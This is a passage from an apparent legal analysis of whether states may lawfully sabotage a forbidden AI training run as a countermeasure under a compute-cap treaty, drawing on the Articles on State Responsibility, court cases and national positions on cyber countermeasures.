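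State A might enter the company's network to find out more. Governments that judge an intrusion by its effects may not require a legal justification if State A only looks. On the French view, State A does need one, but it can justify the intrusion as a countermeasure only if State B has already broken the law, which is what State A is trying to find out. The toolkit accepts that such an intrusion may be reasonable, but warns that it may be wrongful if State B turns out not to be responsible.

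Corfu Channel suggests that courts will have little sympathy for this kind of self-help. After the explosions, Britain swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure them as evidence. The court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Britain was right about the mines and won its claim against Albania over the explosions.

### What inspectors would add

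International inspectors could answer some questions that satellites and intercepted messages leave open. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a Coalition Technical Body would oversee approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. It could examine the code and data for such a run and ask for copies of the partly trained model. With that access to the company's site, inspectors could tell one large run from four smaller ones.

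A finding by inspectors would be better evidence than State A's own intelligence, and State A could more easily show that it had acted reasonably in relying on it. But a court could still decide that the inspectors were wrong and that State A had sabotaged a lawful run, unless the agreement made the finding binding. The parties could agree in advance to be bound by findings between themselves, since Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows special treaty rules to displace the general ones. An inspectorate could also weaken State A's position, because State A would struggle to call its decision reasonable if it acted while inspectors were still on their way or after they had cleared the site.

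Inspections may also be inconclusive. For ambiguous cases, Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest a series of escalating steps, from asking for clarification and investigating to demanding temporary pauses of AI chips or imposing partial penalties. The agreement could make refusal to cooperate with these steps a breach in its own right. State A would then have to prove only that State B had turned the inspectors away, which is far easier than proving what the chips were doing.

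An independent finding would be hardest to obtain against the United States and China, the states that matter most. The draft puts the technical body under an Executive Council, which initially consists of those two countries, and gives each a veto over the body's decisions. Challenge inspections also require the Council's approval by consensus. If State B were either country, it could probably block an official finding against itself, and State A would have to rely on its own evidence.

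### No countermeasure before the breach

Countermeasures require a prior breach, so State A cannot take them merely because it expects one, however good its intelligence. Self-defence may in some circumstances allow earlier action, but only against an armed attack.

The International Court of Justice distinguished preparation from breach in the dispute over the Danube. From November 1991 to October 1992, Czechoslovakia built works to divert the river. The court treated these works as preparation because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned them, and found that the wrongful act occurred only when Czechoslovakia dammed the river. By the same reasoning, a company that buys chips, hires researchers and writes training code has not yet put State B in breach of a cap. Even on day 2 of the training run, when the company has used about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP and has a plan on its servers to use 10^25,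 it has not exceeded the cap.

A treaty can solve much of this problem by making the preparations unlawful, as Scher and colleagues' draft does at several points. The table applies the draft to the running example, assuming that the company secretly assembled its chips after the agreement's initial deadlines for declaring them.

| State B's duty under the draft | When the company's project first conflicts with it |
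|---|---|
| Give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval | When the chips move, before the run |
| Keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility | When the company connects more than 16 of its 10,000 chips |
| Report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts | At the start of the run, which passes 10^22 FLOP after about 42 minutes |
| Prevent any run above 10^24 FLOP | About day 3 |

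If the company were instead retraining a model that existed before the agreement, a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply, and the company would pass it in about seven hours. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so State A would not have to prove the company's intent.

Nuclear inspections work similarly. In September 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to report nuclear material and activities. The board did not have to establish that Iran was building a bomb. An undeclared data centre would likewise be easier to prove than a forbidden training run, because State A could compare the site with State B's declarations without seeing any computation.

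The drawback is that an early breach is usually a lesser one. A missing entry in a chip register would allow State A to respond, but it would justify a much weaker response than a training run at ten times the cap. The draft also contains a broad promise not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. State B could break this promise at a very early stage, but the wording is so vague that State A would face a high risk of misjudging whether it had.

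A government might also announce that it no longer intends to respect the cap. International law appears to have no general rule that treats this as an early breach. The announcement may still count as a repudiation, which would allow the other parties to suspend the treaty for material breach.

If State A identifies the run only on day 60, a month after it finished, the breach of the cap is over. The model still exists, but under Article 14 a breach does not continue just because its effects do. State A can still take countermeasures to obtain reparation, but no longer to stop the run. State B's failure to declare its chips is a separate breach, which continues until it declares them.

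### States outside the agreement

A state that never joined the agreement cannot breach it. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not breach it by acquiring nuclear weapons. If State B had stayed out of the AI agreement, State A could not take countermeasures for breach of the agreement, however far the company's training exceeded the cap. Some drafts provide for action against non-parties, but the parties cannot bind non-parties to the cap by agreeing to it among themselves.

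State A would have to find some other obligation that binds every state. Customary law requires states to prevent serious damage to their neighbours, as an arbitral tribunal held after fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in Washington State. But if a state breaches this duty only when damage occurs, a training run that has not yet harmed anyone is not a breach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies on human rights law, which could require a government to take some precautions against dangerous AI even if it had not joined an AI agreement. However, it would be difficult to derive a limit of 10^24 FLOP from human rights law.

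These gaps would give companies a reason to move computing work abroad. A company in State B could rent chips in State C, which has not joined the agreement and so would owe the parties nothing under it. State B would have promised to control entities "within its jurisdiction", but it and the other parties could disagree over whether that covers a company's work on computers abroad. Baker, Kulp and colleagues see a need for commitments from every state that hosts large-scale AI computing, because such a state could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a party.

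A state that lawfully withdraws is in the same position as one that never joined, but only for conduct after the withdrawal takes effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and an AI agreement might copy that. State B would then remain bound by all its obligations for about 90 days after giving notice, three times as long as the company's run would take. If the company waited to start the run until the notice period ended, State B would not breach the cap.

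Withdrawal would not erase an earlier breach. After two French agents took part in sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, France agreed with New Zealand in 1986 to keep them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but it let them leave early. The obligation had expired by the time a tribunal decided the case, but the tribunal still held France responsible for breaking it. State B would likewise remain responsible for its breach if it left the agreement after the company had finished its run.

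## Which parties to the agreement may respond?

If State A and State B are the only parties and State B breaches the agreement, State A is the injured state and may take countermeasures, because State B owed its obligation to State A alone. The question is harder when an agreement has forty parties, because a party may have a legal interest in a breach that does not injure it, and only injured states have a clear right to take countermeasures.

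### Injured states and states with a legal interest

Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a breach injures a state in any of three situations:

- The responsible state owed the duty to that state individually. For example, a host state owes the protection of an embassy to the country that sent the diplomats, although nearly every state has joined the same treaty on diplomatic relations.
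- The responsible state owed the duty to a group, and the breach specially affects that state. Pollution of the high seas might wash up on the beaches of one country and close its fisheries.
- The responsible state owed the duty to a group, and the breach radically changes the position of all the other members with respect to their own further performance.

A state outside all three may still have rights under Article 48. It must show that the duty protects a collective interest of a group it belongs to, or that the responsible state owed the duty to the international community as a whole, as with the ban on genocide. It can then demand that the responsible state stop the breach, promise not to repeat it, and make reparation to the victims. The International Law Commission describes this list of claims as exhaustive, and it does not include countermeasures.

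A case from the 1920s illustrates the difference. Four states sued Germany for turning the steamship *Wimbledon* away from the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to foreign ships. France claimed and won damages because a French company had borne the loss. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a ruling that Germany had broken the treaty.

State A might claim that a forbidden training run specially affects it, for example because it is State B's main military rival and the most likely target of whatever the model enables State B to do. Most of the forty parties could not make that claim, and if the danger is that an uncontrolled AI system harms everyone, no party is specially affected. Parties that are not specially affected would have to rely on the third situation.

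### Does one violation injure every party?

The third situation concerns interdependent obligations, which each party performs only because all the others do. The Commission's usual example is a disarmament treaty, but it also includes treaties that create nuclear-free zones and any other treaty under which each party's performance "requires the performance of each of the others". A breach injures every other party, even if none suffers measurable damage. For instance, if a party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed a new piece of Antarctica, all the others could demand that it withdraw the claim.

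One can test whether a cap on AI training is of this kind by asking what the other parties would do if they learned that a company in State B had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap of 10^24. Some would have accepted the cap mainly because their rivals did, so State B's violation would remove their reason for complying, just as one side's secret missiles would in a missile treaty. A government that kept to the cap while a rival exceeded it by that much would risk falling behind in military and economic power.

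Another reading is that the cap protects a common interest, and State B owes this obligation to all the parties together (*erga omnes partes*). Human rights treaties are the clearest case. If one party tortures prisoners, the others still have just as much reason not to. The preamble to Scher and colleagues' draft partly supports this reading, because the danger it describes does not depend on who builds superintelligence. A government that believed in that danger would keep to the cap even after State B had broken it, because a second forbidden run would only add to the danger.

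The authorities do not clearly separate interdependent obligations from obligations *erga omnes partes*. Dias lists treaties on nuclear materials and weapons among those that create duties *erga omnes partes*, while the Commission uses nuclear-free-zone treaties as an example of both kinds. The Commission also accepts that Articles 42 and 48 can apply to the same breach. An AI agreement could well serve a common interest and still depend on everyone's compliance. There is a good case that the cap is interdependent, because a state that wanted to limit its own training regardless of what others did would not need a treaty.

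The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, offers a useful precedent from arms control. When the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty in 2023, it said that years of effort to bring Russia back into compliance had included "lawful countermeasures". This fits the view that each party to an arms limit may respond in its own right, though the phrase alone does not show whether the United States regarded itself as injured.

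Even under an interdependent treaty, some breaches are too small to injure every party. The Commission wanted the category to be narrow, and requires a breach that radically affects the rights or performance of all the other parties. A run at ten times the cap would probably qualify, but a failure to declare 17 chips, one over the draft's limit, would not. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips falls between these cases, and State A could argue that nobody can rely on the cap if clusters of that size go undeclared. This requirement weakens the advantage of the reporting duties, because the breaches easiest to prove are often the least likely to injure every party.

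### What depends on the choice

The choice affects suspension as well as countermeasures. The Commission modelled this part of Article 42 on Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which lets any party respond to a material breach of this kind of treaty by suspending its own performance towards all the other parties, not only the violator. For a training cap, only this kind of suspension makes sense, because State A cannot exceed the cap towards State B while respecting it towards everyone else.

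If the cap is interdependent, the breach injures all 39 other parties. Article 46 allows each of them to pursue State B separately, so State A would not need a vote or anyone's permission. State B also could not end the matter by settling with State A alone, because a settlement rules out claims for reparation only if all the injured states agree to it.

The drawback is that 39 governments may each act on their own reading of the evidence. Suppose three of them secretly sabotage the run, one after another, and each causes a ten-day pause. The company loses thirty days, although each government thought ten were enough. The Commission expects injured states to coordinate their claims so that nobody collects compensation twice, but the Articles contain no procedure for coordinating countermeasures.

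If the cap only protects a common interest, State A is not itself injured unless the breach specially affects it. It can still demand that State B stop the run. Whether it may then sabotage the run depends on whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures, which the International Law Commission deliberately left open in 2001.

### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

Under Article 54, the rules on countermeasures do not affect the right of a state with a legal interest to take "lawful measures" to end a breach. The Commission avoided the word "countermeasures" to leave open whether such a state may take them. Article 54 therefore preserves any right to take countermeasures that the state has under international law, but does not create one.

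The Commission's special rapporteur, James Crawford, prepared an earlier draft in 2000 that would have recognised the right. Dias recounts that many governments were hesitant or opposed. Some feared that states would use the right to bypass the Security Council, or that powerful states would abuse it because nobody had defined the relevant duties precisely. Others doubted that countermeasures by several states at once could stay proportionate. China was among the opponents in 2001. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) reports that supporters replied that the UN's own enforcement was weak and that a peaceful remedy might keep states from using force. The Commission concluded that there was "no clearly recognized entitlement" and left the matter to later practice.

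The later debate concerns two different claims:

- A **third-party countermeasure** depends on the kind of duty that the responsible state broke. If the breach does not injure State C, a party to the AI agreement, but State C sabotages the run to protect the parties' common interest, it is taking a third-party countermeasure.
- A **collective countermeasure** depends on a request from an injured state. If the breach injures State A, and State A asks its ally State D to sabotage the run, State D is taking a collective countermeasure. State D need not be a party to the AI agreement.

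Governments and scholars often confuse the two, according to Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*.

Third-party countermeasures have more state practice behind them. Since 2001, groups of states have frozen assets, restricted trade or banned flights in response to abuses in Myanmar, Libya and Syria and to Russia's attacks on Ukraine. Dias sees growing support for a right to take such measures, but not yet enough evidence that one exists. Some of the measures may have been lawful even without such a right, which makes them weaker evidence for it. For example, Syria was not a member of the World Trade Organization, so many of the trade restrictions against it may not have breached any obligation.

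Another problem is that governments seldom give a legal reason. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav airlines immediately because of the crisis in Kosovo, although its aviation treaty with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. It said that President Milošević had forfeited the notice period "on moral and political grounds", which is not a claim to a legal right. The European Union came closer to claiming a legal right with its sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. Its diplomatic service concluded in a 2022 research paper that the sanctions were lawful third-party countermeasures, and when its member states then renewed them, they added a reference to Russia's breach of a peremptory norm.

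These examples are quite different from a breach of an AI agreement. Most concern aggression or grave human rights abuses, and Delerue reports that no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure of any kind. The 2017 dispute with Qatar is a closer parallel. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their land, sea and air links with Qatar and called this a countermeasure, partly for Qatar's alleged breach of the Riyadh Agreements, a set of regional security commitments. Some of the four said Qatar had injured them directly. Delerue thinks the measures of the others can count as third-party countermeasures for breach of a duty owed to a group, which is the kind of duty an AI agreement would create.

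### What governments have said

By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace. Delerue found that 11 of them had addressed countermeasures by uninjured states, from Estonia in May 2019 to Colombia in February 2025. Six of the 11 clearly support some form of these countermeasures: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland.

| State | Third-party countermeasures | Collective countermeasures |
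|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, Ireland | Permitted | Permitted |
| Austria, Colombia, Poland | Permitted | No stated view |
| Estonia | No stated view | Permitted (since 2021) |
| New Zealand | No stated view | Open to the idea |
| Denmark | Open to the idea | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Unclear | Unclear |
| Canada, France | No stated view | Not permitted |

Six supporters out of 33 are weak evidence of a new rule, especially since the six don't agree with one another. Seven of the 11 states belong to the UN's Western group, two to the Eastern European group and two to the Latin American and Caribbean group, so none is African or Asian. The African Union's common position omits countermeasures. The European Union's declaration doesn't mention uninjured states, which is unsurprising because two of its members, France and Estonia, disagree about them. Delerue concludes that no generally accepted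 approach has emerged.

The supporters' wording also fits an AI agreement badly. Poland and Ireland refer mainly to breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression. Austria and Colombia refer to duties *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the whole international community, but State B would owe its duty to respect the cap only to the other parties. Austria adds that cyber activities would rarely breach a duty *erga omnes*. Costa Rica's position helps State A most because it cites Article 48, which also covers duties owed to a group of states.

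Neither the United States nor China is among the 11. China's 2021 position on cyberspace does not mention countermeasures, and in 2017 a Chinese representative urged states to avoid "introducing force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace". If State B were China, it could point to a long record of doubt about whether an uninjured state has the right to take countermeasures against it.

### Could an ally act at the injured state's request?

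Estonia's interest in collective countermeasures comes from 2007, when three weeks of cyberattacks overloaded the websites of its government, banks and media with traffic. Estonia accused Russia, but its allies could have joined in self-defence only against an armed attack, and the cyberattacks were probably too mild to count as one. A small state in that position has the right to take countermeasures but may lack the means.

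Schmitt and Watts base their argument on this problem. They accept that the law is unsettled, but conclude that a state may lawfully take cyber countermeasures on behalf of an injured state. Otherwise, they argue, weak states would have to build their own cyber weapons or would be tempted to exaggerate an incident into an armed attack. Schmitt previously held the opposite view, but changed his mind as cyber threats grew and after discussions with officials in many countries.

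The main obstacle to countermeasures by third states is the Nicaragua judgment of 1986. The International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged acts against its neighbours could have justified proportionate countermeasures by those neighbours, but not by "a third State, the United States". Schmitt and Watts think the court did not rule on peaceful measures that an injured state had asked for, because the United States had used force and the court found no clear request for help from the victims. Crawford also thought that a request might have changed the result. But the court added that the acts "particularly" could not justify intervention involving force, which suggests that it was rejecting peaceful countermeasures by a third state as well.

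Dias disagrees with Schmitt and Watts, and denies that a state with no legal interest in the breach may take countermeasures for another. Miles Jackson and Federica Paddeu also argue against such a right in *The Countermeasures of Others*, a 2024 article that Dias cites. This more cautious view seems to describe current law better. State D would be breaking its own obligations to State B, so it would need a rule that excuses doing so. The lack of a rule clearly forbidding collective countermeasures is not enough. Schmitt and Watts answer that a state may adopt a reasonable interpretation in good faith while the law is unclear. State B could reply that France and Canada have considered the same question and said no.

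The policy arguments against collective countermeasures are also weaker for an AI agreement than for ordinary cyberattacks. Opponents fear that each additional state that responds raises the risk of escalation and of blaming the wrong party. That risk would be serious if State D relied on State A's word about what 10,000 chips were computing.

### A party without cyber capability

Suppose that State C is a party to the AI agreement but lacks the skills to sabotage the run. If the cap is interdependent, State C may not need the disputed right to collective countermeasures, because any other party with the necessary skills is also injured and can respond on its own behalf. State C needs that right only if its one willing ally is State D, which did not join the agreement.

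If the cap protects only a common interest, a request from State C does not help, because collective countermeasures require a request from an injured state and there may be none. State C and its allies would have to rely on third-party countermeasures. State D could not easily use them because no state owed it an obligation to observe the cap.

An injured State C could also respond without a cyber operation. Schmitt and Watts give the example of a coastal state that closes its territorial sea to the other side's ships. But access to a small state's ports or airspace may matter little to a major AI power.

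An injured state can also take its own cyber countermeasure with outside help. Dias considers such help lawful if it breaks no other rule, and says it can include money, training, intelligence, and defensive software or hardware. A helper may even play an active but secondary part in the operation. Canada rejects collective countermeasures but accepts that other states may assist an injured state that lacks technical or legal expertise, provided that the injured state alone decides how to respond.

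State D could therefore train State C's operators and tell them where the chips are. If State D broke into the company's network to locate the chips, the intrusion might separately breach State B's sovereignty. If State D's own operators carried out the sabotage on State D's orders, it would normally be State D's act, even if State C had asked for it.

Lending personnel might avoid that result. Under Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct can count as the borrowing state's. State D would have to put its cyber unit under State C's exclusive direction and control, and few governments would do that with people who know their most secret methods. Delerue notes that states have said almost nothing about this option in their positions on cyberspace.

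If State C was wrong about the breach, State D could be responsible for assisting unlawful sabotage, provided it knew the relevant facts.

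## What conditions must a countermeasure meet, and can sabotage meet them?

Suppose State A is an injured state with sound evidence and wants to defend sabotage as a countermeasure. Besides being proportionate and staying below the use of force, the sabotage must satisfy Articles 49 to 53 of the Articles on State Responsibility. These limit what a countermeasure may aim to achieve, how long its effects may last and whom it may harm, and they require State A to tell State B certain things first. Rules 20 to 22 and 25 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 apply most of the same conditions to cyber operations.

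Governments do not accept all of the conditions as customary law. Dias reports that Bahrain, Ireland and Singapore were among the states that questioned some of them during the International Law Commission's drafting, and that the United States called every condition beyond necessity and proportionality "far from clear". States broadly agree on the purpose of countermeasures, the need to demand compliance first and the duty to stop once the other state complies. They disagree most about the duty to give notice and offer negotiations.

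### May State A stop the run itself?

Article 49 allows a countermeasure only "in order to induce" the responsible state to stop the breach, if it is continuing, and repair the harm. Read narrowly, this lets State A only put pressure on State B's government until the government stops the run. A broader reading also lets State A stop the run directly. Sabotage depends heavily on the broader reading, because pausing the company's chips stops the run whether or not State B's government changes its mind.

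Dias favours the broader reading. Several governments spoke of obtaining or securing compliance in their comments on the drafts, and the Commission's reports treated direct and indirect measures as equivalent. The two can also be impossible to tell apart. A state that freezes foreign assets may be pressing their owner to comply, preventing the owner from using them to break the law, or both. Some governments give direct action as their example of a cyber countermeasure. In the national positions in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, the Netherlands describes shutting down networks that another state is using for a cyberattack, and Norway describes disrupting a state's ability to interfere in an election.

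Some authority supports the narrow reading. *Countermeasures*, which prints the Commission's articles and commentary with later decisions, includes a 2005 World Trade Organization panel ruling on Mexican taxes on soft drinks. The panel remarked that Article 49 refers to inducing compliance, not to enforcement. But it was interpreting a trade agreement, not deciding whether a state may halt a breach directly. Denmark requires an intention to compel the other state to change its behaviour. A pause can meet that test if State A announces the pause and says what would end it.

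Even the broader reading gives little support for corrupting training data. If State A secretly corrupts the data on day 10, the breach still continues until day 29, and State A achieves only a worse model. This might serve the agreement's wider aim of preventing dangerous AI, but it neither stops the breach nor obtains reparation, and a tribunal could easily regard it as punishment.

Dias considers a countermeasure unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, if it cannot lead the other state to stop the breach or repair the harm. Once the run is over, State A can seek only reparation, so disabling the chips would have to serve an aim such as pressing State B to delete the model.

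### Temporary, and reversible where possible

Article 49 limits countermeasures to the non-performance of obligations "for the time being". State A must also choose measures that let it resume performance afterwards, but only "as far as possible". In its commentary in *Countermeasures*, the Commission explains that an injured state with a choice of lawful and effective measures should select one it can undo. It accepts that some effects will outlast the measure, but warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

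A pause meets both conditions well. State A can release the chips as soon as State B complies. The company cannot recover the lost days, but an airline cannot recover the revenue it loses while its route is suspended either.

Permanently disabling the chips is much harder to defend, because lifting the measure would not restore the company's hardware, which is worth over $300 million. If State A can pause the chips, it has an effective, reversible alternative and should not disable them. Its argument for disabling them is stronger if it cannot impose a pause, or if the company has already found a way around one.

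Lawyers have a similar dispute over Russia's frozen central bank assets. Some say that other states may freeze the money but not confiscate it, because confiscation is irreversible. Dias replies that a state could, at least in theory, return the money once Russia complied. By that reasoning, State A could promise to replace the chips after State B stopped the run. The promise would have to be credible, and replacing the chips would be expensive.

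Wiping out the work done so far falls between these cases. The company can repeat ten days of computing, but State A cannot restore the lost time. State A's best argument is that it has nothing to restore, because State B had no right to let the company build a model above the cap, and returning the model would bring back the violation. The argument is attractive, but it goes further than anything in the commentary, and the option of pausing the work instead also counts against it. Denmark says that the meaning of reversibility for cyber operations "is not clear".

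### Obligations that State A must still respect

Under Article 50, a countermeasure may not breach certain obligations. These include the ban on force, protections for fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms (rules that states cannot set aside by agreement).

Human rights are the most likely of these to restrict sabotage. Suppose the company's data centre also stores patients' records for hospitals. Pausing only the training run would not affect the hospitals, but shutting down the whole site could endanger lives. The Commission did not specify which rights are "fundamental". Dias thinks it matters more whether the operation would breach State A's existing human rights obligations, though lawyers disagree about how far a state owes such obligations to people abroad.

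Customers of the company's chatbot would have a weaker complaint. In the report *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a group of Chinese and European lawyers doubts that even internet access is a fundamental right in this sense (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024).

State A must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and of their premises, archives and documents. It can expel State B's science attaché, because expulsion is lawful anyway, but it cannot search the embassy for evidence about the run. The Commission reasons that countermeasures against diplomats would turn them into hostages, and that the two governments need a channel for settling the dispute.

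### Companies and third states

A countermeasure must be directed at the responsible state. Sabotage of a private company's chips may meet this condition, even if State B's only wrong was failing to stop the company, because Article 49 defines a countermeasure by the obligation that the injured state stops performing. When State A enters a computer in State B, it sets aside its duty to respect State B's sovereignty, which it owes to State B and not to the company. The harm to the company can then count as a side effect. The Commission accepts that companies may lose business or even go bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement.

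This reasoning applies less easily when the company is the intended target, as it would be here. Dias says that a state may direct countermeasures at a company's property if the company's conduct is legally the state's own, and that countermeasures may also harm private equipment that the responsible state is using to commit the breach. Neither description quite fits a company whose government merely failed to supervise it. Denmark says only that a countermeasure may "in some circumstances" be directed against a non-state actor. State A would have a stronger case if it could show that the government had adopted the run as its own, or had refused to act after learning of it.

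A company may also have its own rights under an investment treaty. In 2008 a tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement considered a Mexican tax that Mexico defended as a countermeasure against the United States. *Countermeasures* reports that the tribunal said a countermeasure may affect a third party's interests but not its rights. The tribunal found that the agreement gave the claimant, Corn Products International, rights separate from those of the United States, so Mexico's complaint against the United States was no defence to the company's claim. State A would face this problem mainly if it seized a company's assets on its own territory and an investment treaty protected them.

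Other countries have firmer protection. If the company keeps a copy of the model on a server in State C, which has broken no obligation, State B's breach does not excuse State A for intruding into State C to delete it. Rule 25 of the Tallinn Manual prohibits countermeasures that violate duties owed to third states, and State C could demand reparation or take countermeasures of its own. State A could lawfully act against the server as a countermeasure only if State C had also broken the law, for example by knowingly letting others use its territory to violate State A's rights. Because AI companies often spread their work across several countries, pausing only the chips in State B may be the most that State A can legally justify, even if that leaves a copy of the model untouched.

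Indirect losses are different. If a bank in State C rents computing from the same company and its service slows down, State C cannot complain unless the slowdown violates one of its rights. Chen and colleagues record that the European members would count such effects when judging proportionality, while the Chinese members would have the injured state prioritize measures that least affect other countries.

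### Demand, notice and an offer to negotiate

Under Article 52, State A must call on State B to stop the breach and repair the harm, notify State B of its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. It may do these things close together or even at the same time. It does not have to say which countermeasure it intends to use.

In urgent cases, an injured state may take the countermeasures "necessary to preserve its rights" without first giving notice or offering negotiations. The Commission had in mind a state that empties its bank accounts as soon as it hears that they will be frozen. The exception protects the injured state's right to take countermeasures as well as the right that the other state has violated. A company warned on day 10 could move its partly trained model out of reach, so State A has a good argument for giving no notice of the sabotage.

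The exception does not cover the demand to stop. Dias found that at least five states (Costa Rica, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) think an injured state may sometimes omit the demand when it has to act immediately. Dias considers this too little practice to change the rule. The demand is also easy to make, because it needs no special form and an earlier public condemnation of the same breach may be enough. In urgent cases, the state can act immediately after making it. State A could therefore pause the chips minutes after calling on State B to halt the run.

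Dias is less sure that customary law requires a state to give notice and offer negotiations, even in non-urgent cases. Governments including Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have rejected a strict duty to do so. Dias proposes that a state may omit both steps if they would defeat the countermeasure's purpose and the two sides can still settle the dispute peacefully afterwards.

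### What five days cost

An AI agreement may add its own deadlines. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern about its compliance, and five days to provide clarification. The table shows how far the run would get if State A raised its concern on day 10, waited for the answer and then spent a week negotiating.

| Day | Stage of the dispute | Computing used so far | Share of the planned run |
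|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | State A raises its concern | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 34% |
| 11.5 | Deadline for State B to acknowledge it | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 39% |
| 15 | Deadline for State B to clarify | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 51% |
| 22 | A week of negotiation ends | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 75% |
| 29 | The run finishes | 10^25 FLOP | 100% |

State B could say that nothing was urgent on day 10, because State A would still have two weeks to act after the five days. But during those five days the company would use another 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which alone exceeds the cap for a whole run. State A wants to preserve its right to have State B keep to the cap, and every day of waiting takes the company further above the cap.

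This strongly supports an urgent pause. The case for urgently disabling the chips is weaker because the Commission's examples of urgent measures are temporary stay orders and asset freezes, which keep things as they are while the parties argue.

Even in an urgent case, State A must follow the agreement's own procedure. Article 50 requires a state taking countermeasures to keep meeting its obligations under any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and the responsible state, and the exception in Article 52 does not change that. If the agreement required State A to wait for clarification before taking any countermeasure, it would have to wait until day 15 and let the run reach the halfway point. But the two deadlines in the draft bind State B, which has to answer, so State A can probably act while it waits. State B could argue that a right to five days for an explanation means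 little if State A acts on the first day.

State A would do best to send its demand and request for clarification on day 10 and pause the run immediately afterwards. The company would then still be at 34% when the five days ended. If State B showed on day 15 that the chips had been used for four smaller runs, each below the cap, State A would have to release the chips. It would also owe reparation for the five lost days, as it would for any mistaken countermeasure.

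### Can covert sabotage satisfy a duty to notify?

State A might want to hide its part in the sabotage, perhaps to protect its methods or avoid retaliation. Several governments accept some secrecy. Norway would allow a countermeasure without prior notice if notice might reveal sensitive methods or capabilities or prevent the measure from working. Israel sees no absolute duty to warn the other side about a cyber countermeasure. Costa Rica would waive all three communications if they would defeat the purpose of the measure.

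In 2018 the United Kingdom said that when it responded to covert cyber intrusions it was not always obliged to give notice, because the law could not require it to expose "highly sensitive capabilities". State A could not simply rely on that statement when responding to a forbidden training run, which is secret but is not an intrusion into anyone's network.

These positions mostly concern notice before the act, but permanent secrecy causes further difficulties. State B cannot give in to pressure if it mistakes the pause for a hardware fault, and it cannot negotiate an end to a measure it does not know about. Dias's proposal would not cover permanent secrecy, because it allows a state to delay notice only if there is still a chance to settle the dispute.

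State A can keep its methods secret without hiding the countermeasure. It could condemn the run publicly on day 10, call on State B to stop it, and say after the pause has begun that it will lift its countermeasures when State B complies. State B would know why its chips had stopped and how to get them running again, but not how State A had stopped them. The same approach works badly for corrupted data, because the company could throw out the data and start again as soon as it learned of the corruption.

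### When a court has the case, and when State B complies

State A must suspend any countermeasures, and may not take new ones, once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. If State B brought a case on day 12 but let the run continue, State A could keep its pause in place. If State B instead ordered the company to stop and then went to court, State A would have to release the chips without undue delay. The Commission reasons that a court can protect State A in the meantime by ordering provisional measures.

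A case before the Security Council does not bar countermeasures, because the Council is a political body. A case before an arbitral tribunal does not bar them either until the parties have appointed its members, which could easily take longer than the 19 days left in the run on day 10. If State B refuses to take part in the proceedings or ignores an order, State A may resume its countermeasures.

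If State A pauses the run, State B could argue under this rule that the breach has ceased because no computing is taking place, even though only State A's action stopped it. State A has a good answer if State B's duty is to prohibit and prevent forbidden training, because State B is still doing neither. State A is in a worse position if the run has finished by itself, because State B could then go to court promptly after day 29 and prevent State A from using countermeasures to obtain reparation.

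Under Article 53, State A must end its countermeasures as soon as State B has stopped the breach and made reparation. A promise to comply does not oblige State A to end them. In a 2008 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body read Article 53 as allowing countermeasures to continue until the responsible state has fully complied. State A could therefore maintain its pause until inspectors confirm that the company has abandoned the run, but it could not keep the chips idle afterwards to prevent another attempt.

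### Governments that object to cyber countermeasures

Dias names Brazil, China and Cuba as states that have objected to countermeasures in cyberspace. Brazil, whose objection is the broadest, questioned in 2021 whether there was enough practice to establish any customary rule on the legality and conditions of countermeasures, and called for more discussion of whether they are lawful. It also warned that states might blame the wrong party and that fast cyber exchanges could escalate into physical conflict.

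China accepted countermeasures with restrictions in 2001. In 2017 it objected to their use in cyberspace, but it has since been silent on the issue. Chen and colleagues attribute this silence to China's possible need to justify some of its own actions as countermeasures, since its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law provides for freezing foreigners' property and banning business with them. Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Pakistan have published positions on international law in cyberspace that do not mention countermeasures.

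The Chinese members of the group do not speak for their government, but their views suggest what China would argue if it were State B. They think it is unclear whether cyber countermeasures are permitted, because states have not agreed on how the safeguards against abuse should work online. They would also require an injured state to seek a settlement first in every case, even an urgent one, though a request to negotiate might be enough. The European members accept that an urgent countermeasure can come before any offer to negotiate. State A would lose almost nothing by sending an offer to negotiate with its demand on day 10, and doing so would largely satisfy both the Chinese and the European members.

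State A could avoid the objection to cyber methods by choosing another kind of countermeasure, such as freezing State B's assets. Brazil's doubts would still apply, since they extend to countermeasures of every kind.

### The New START precedent

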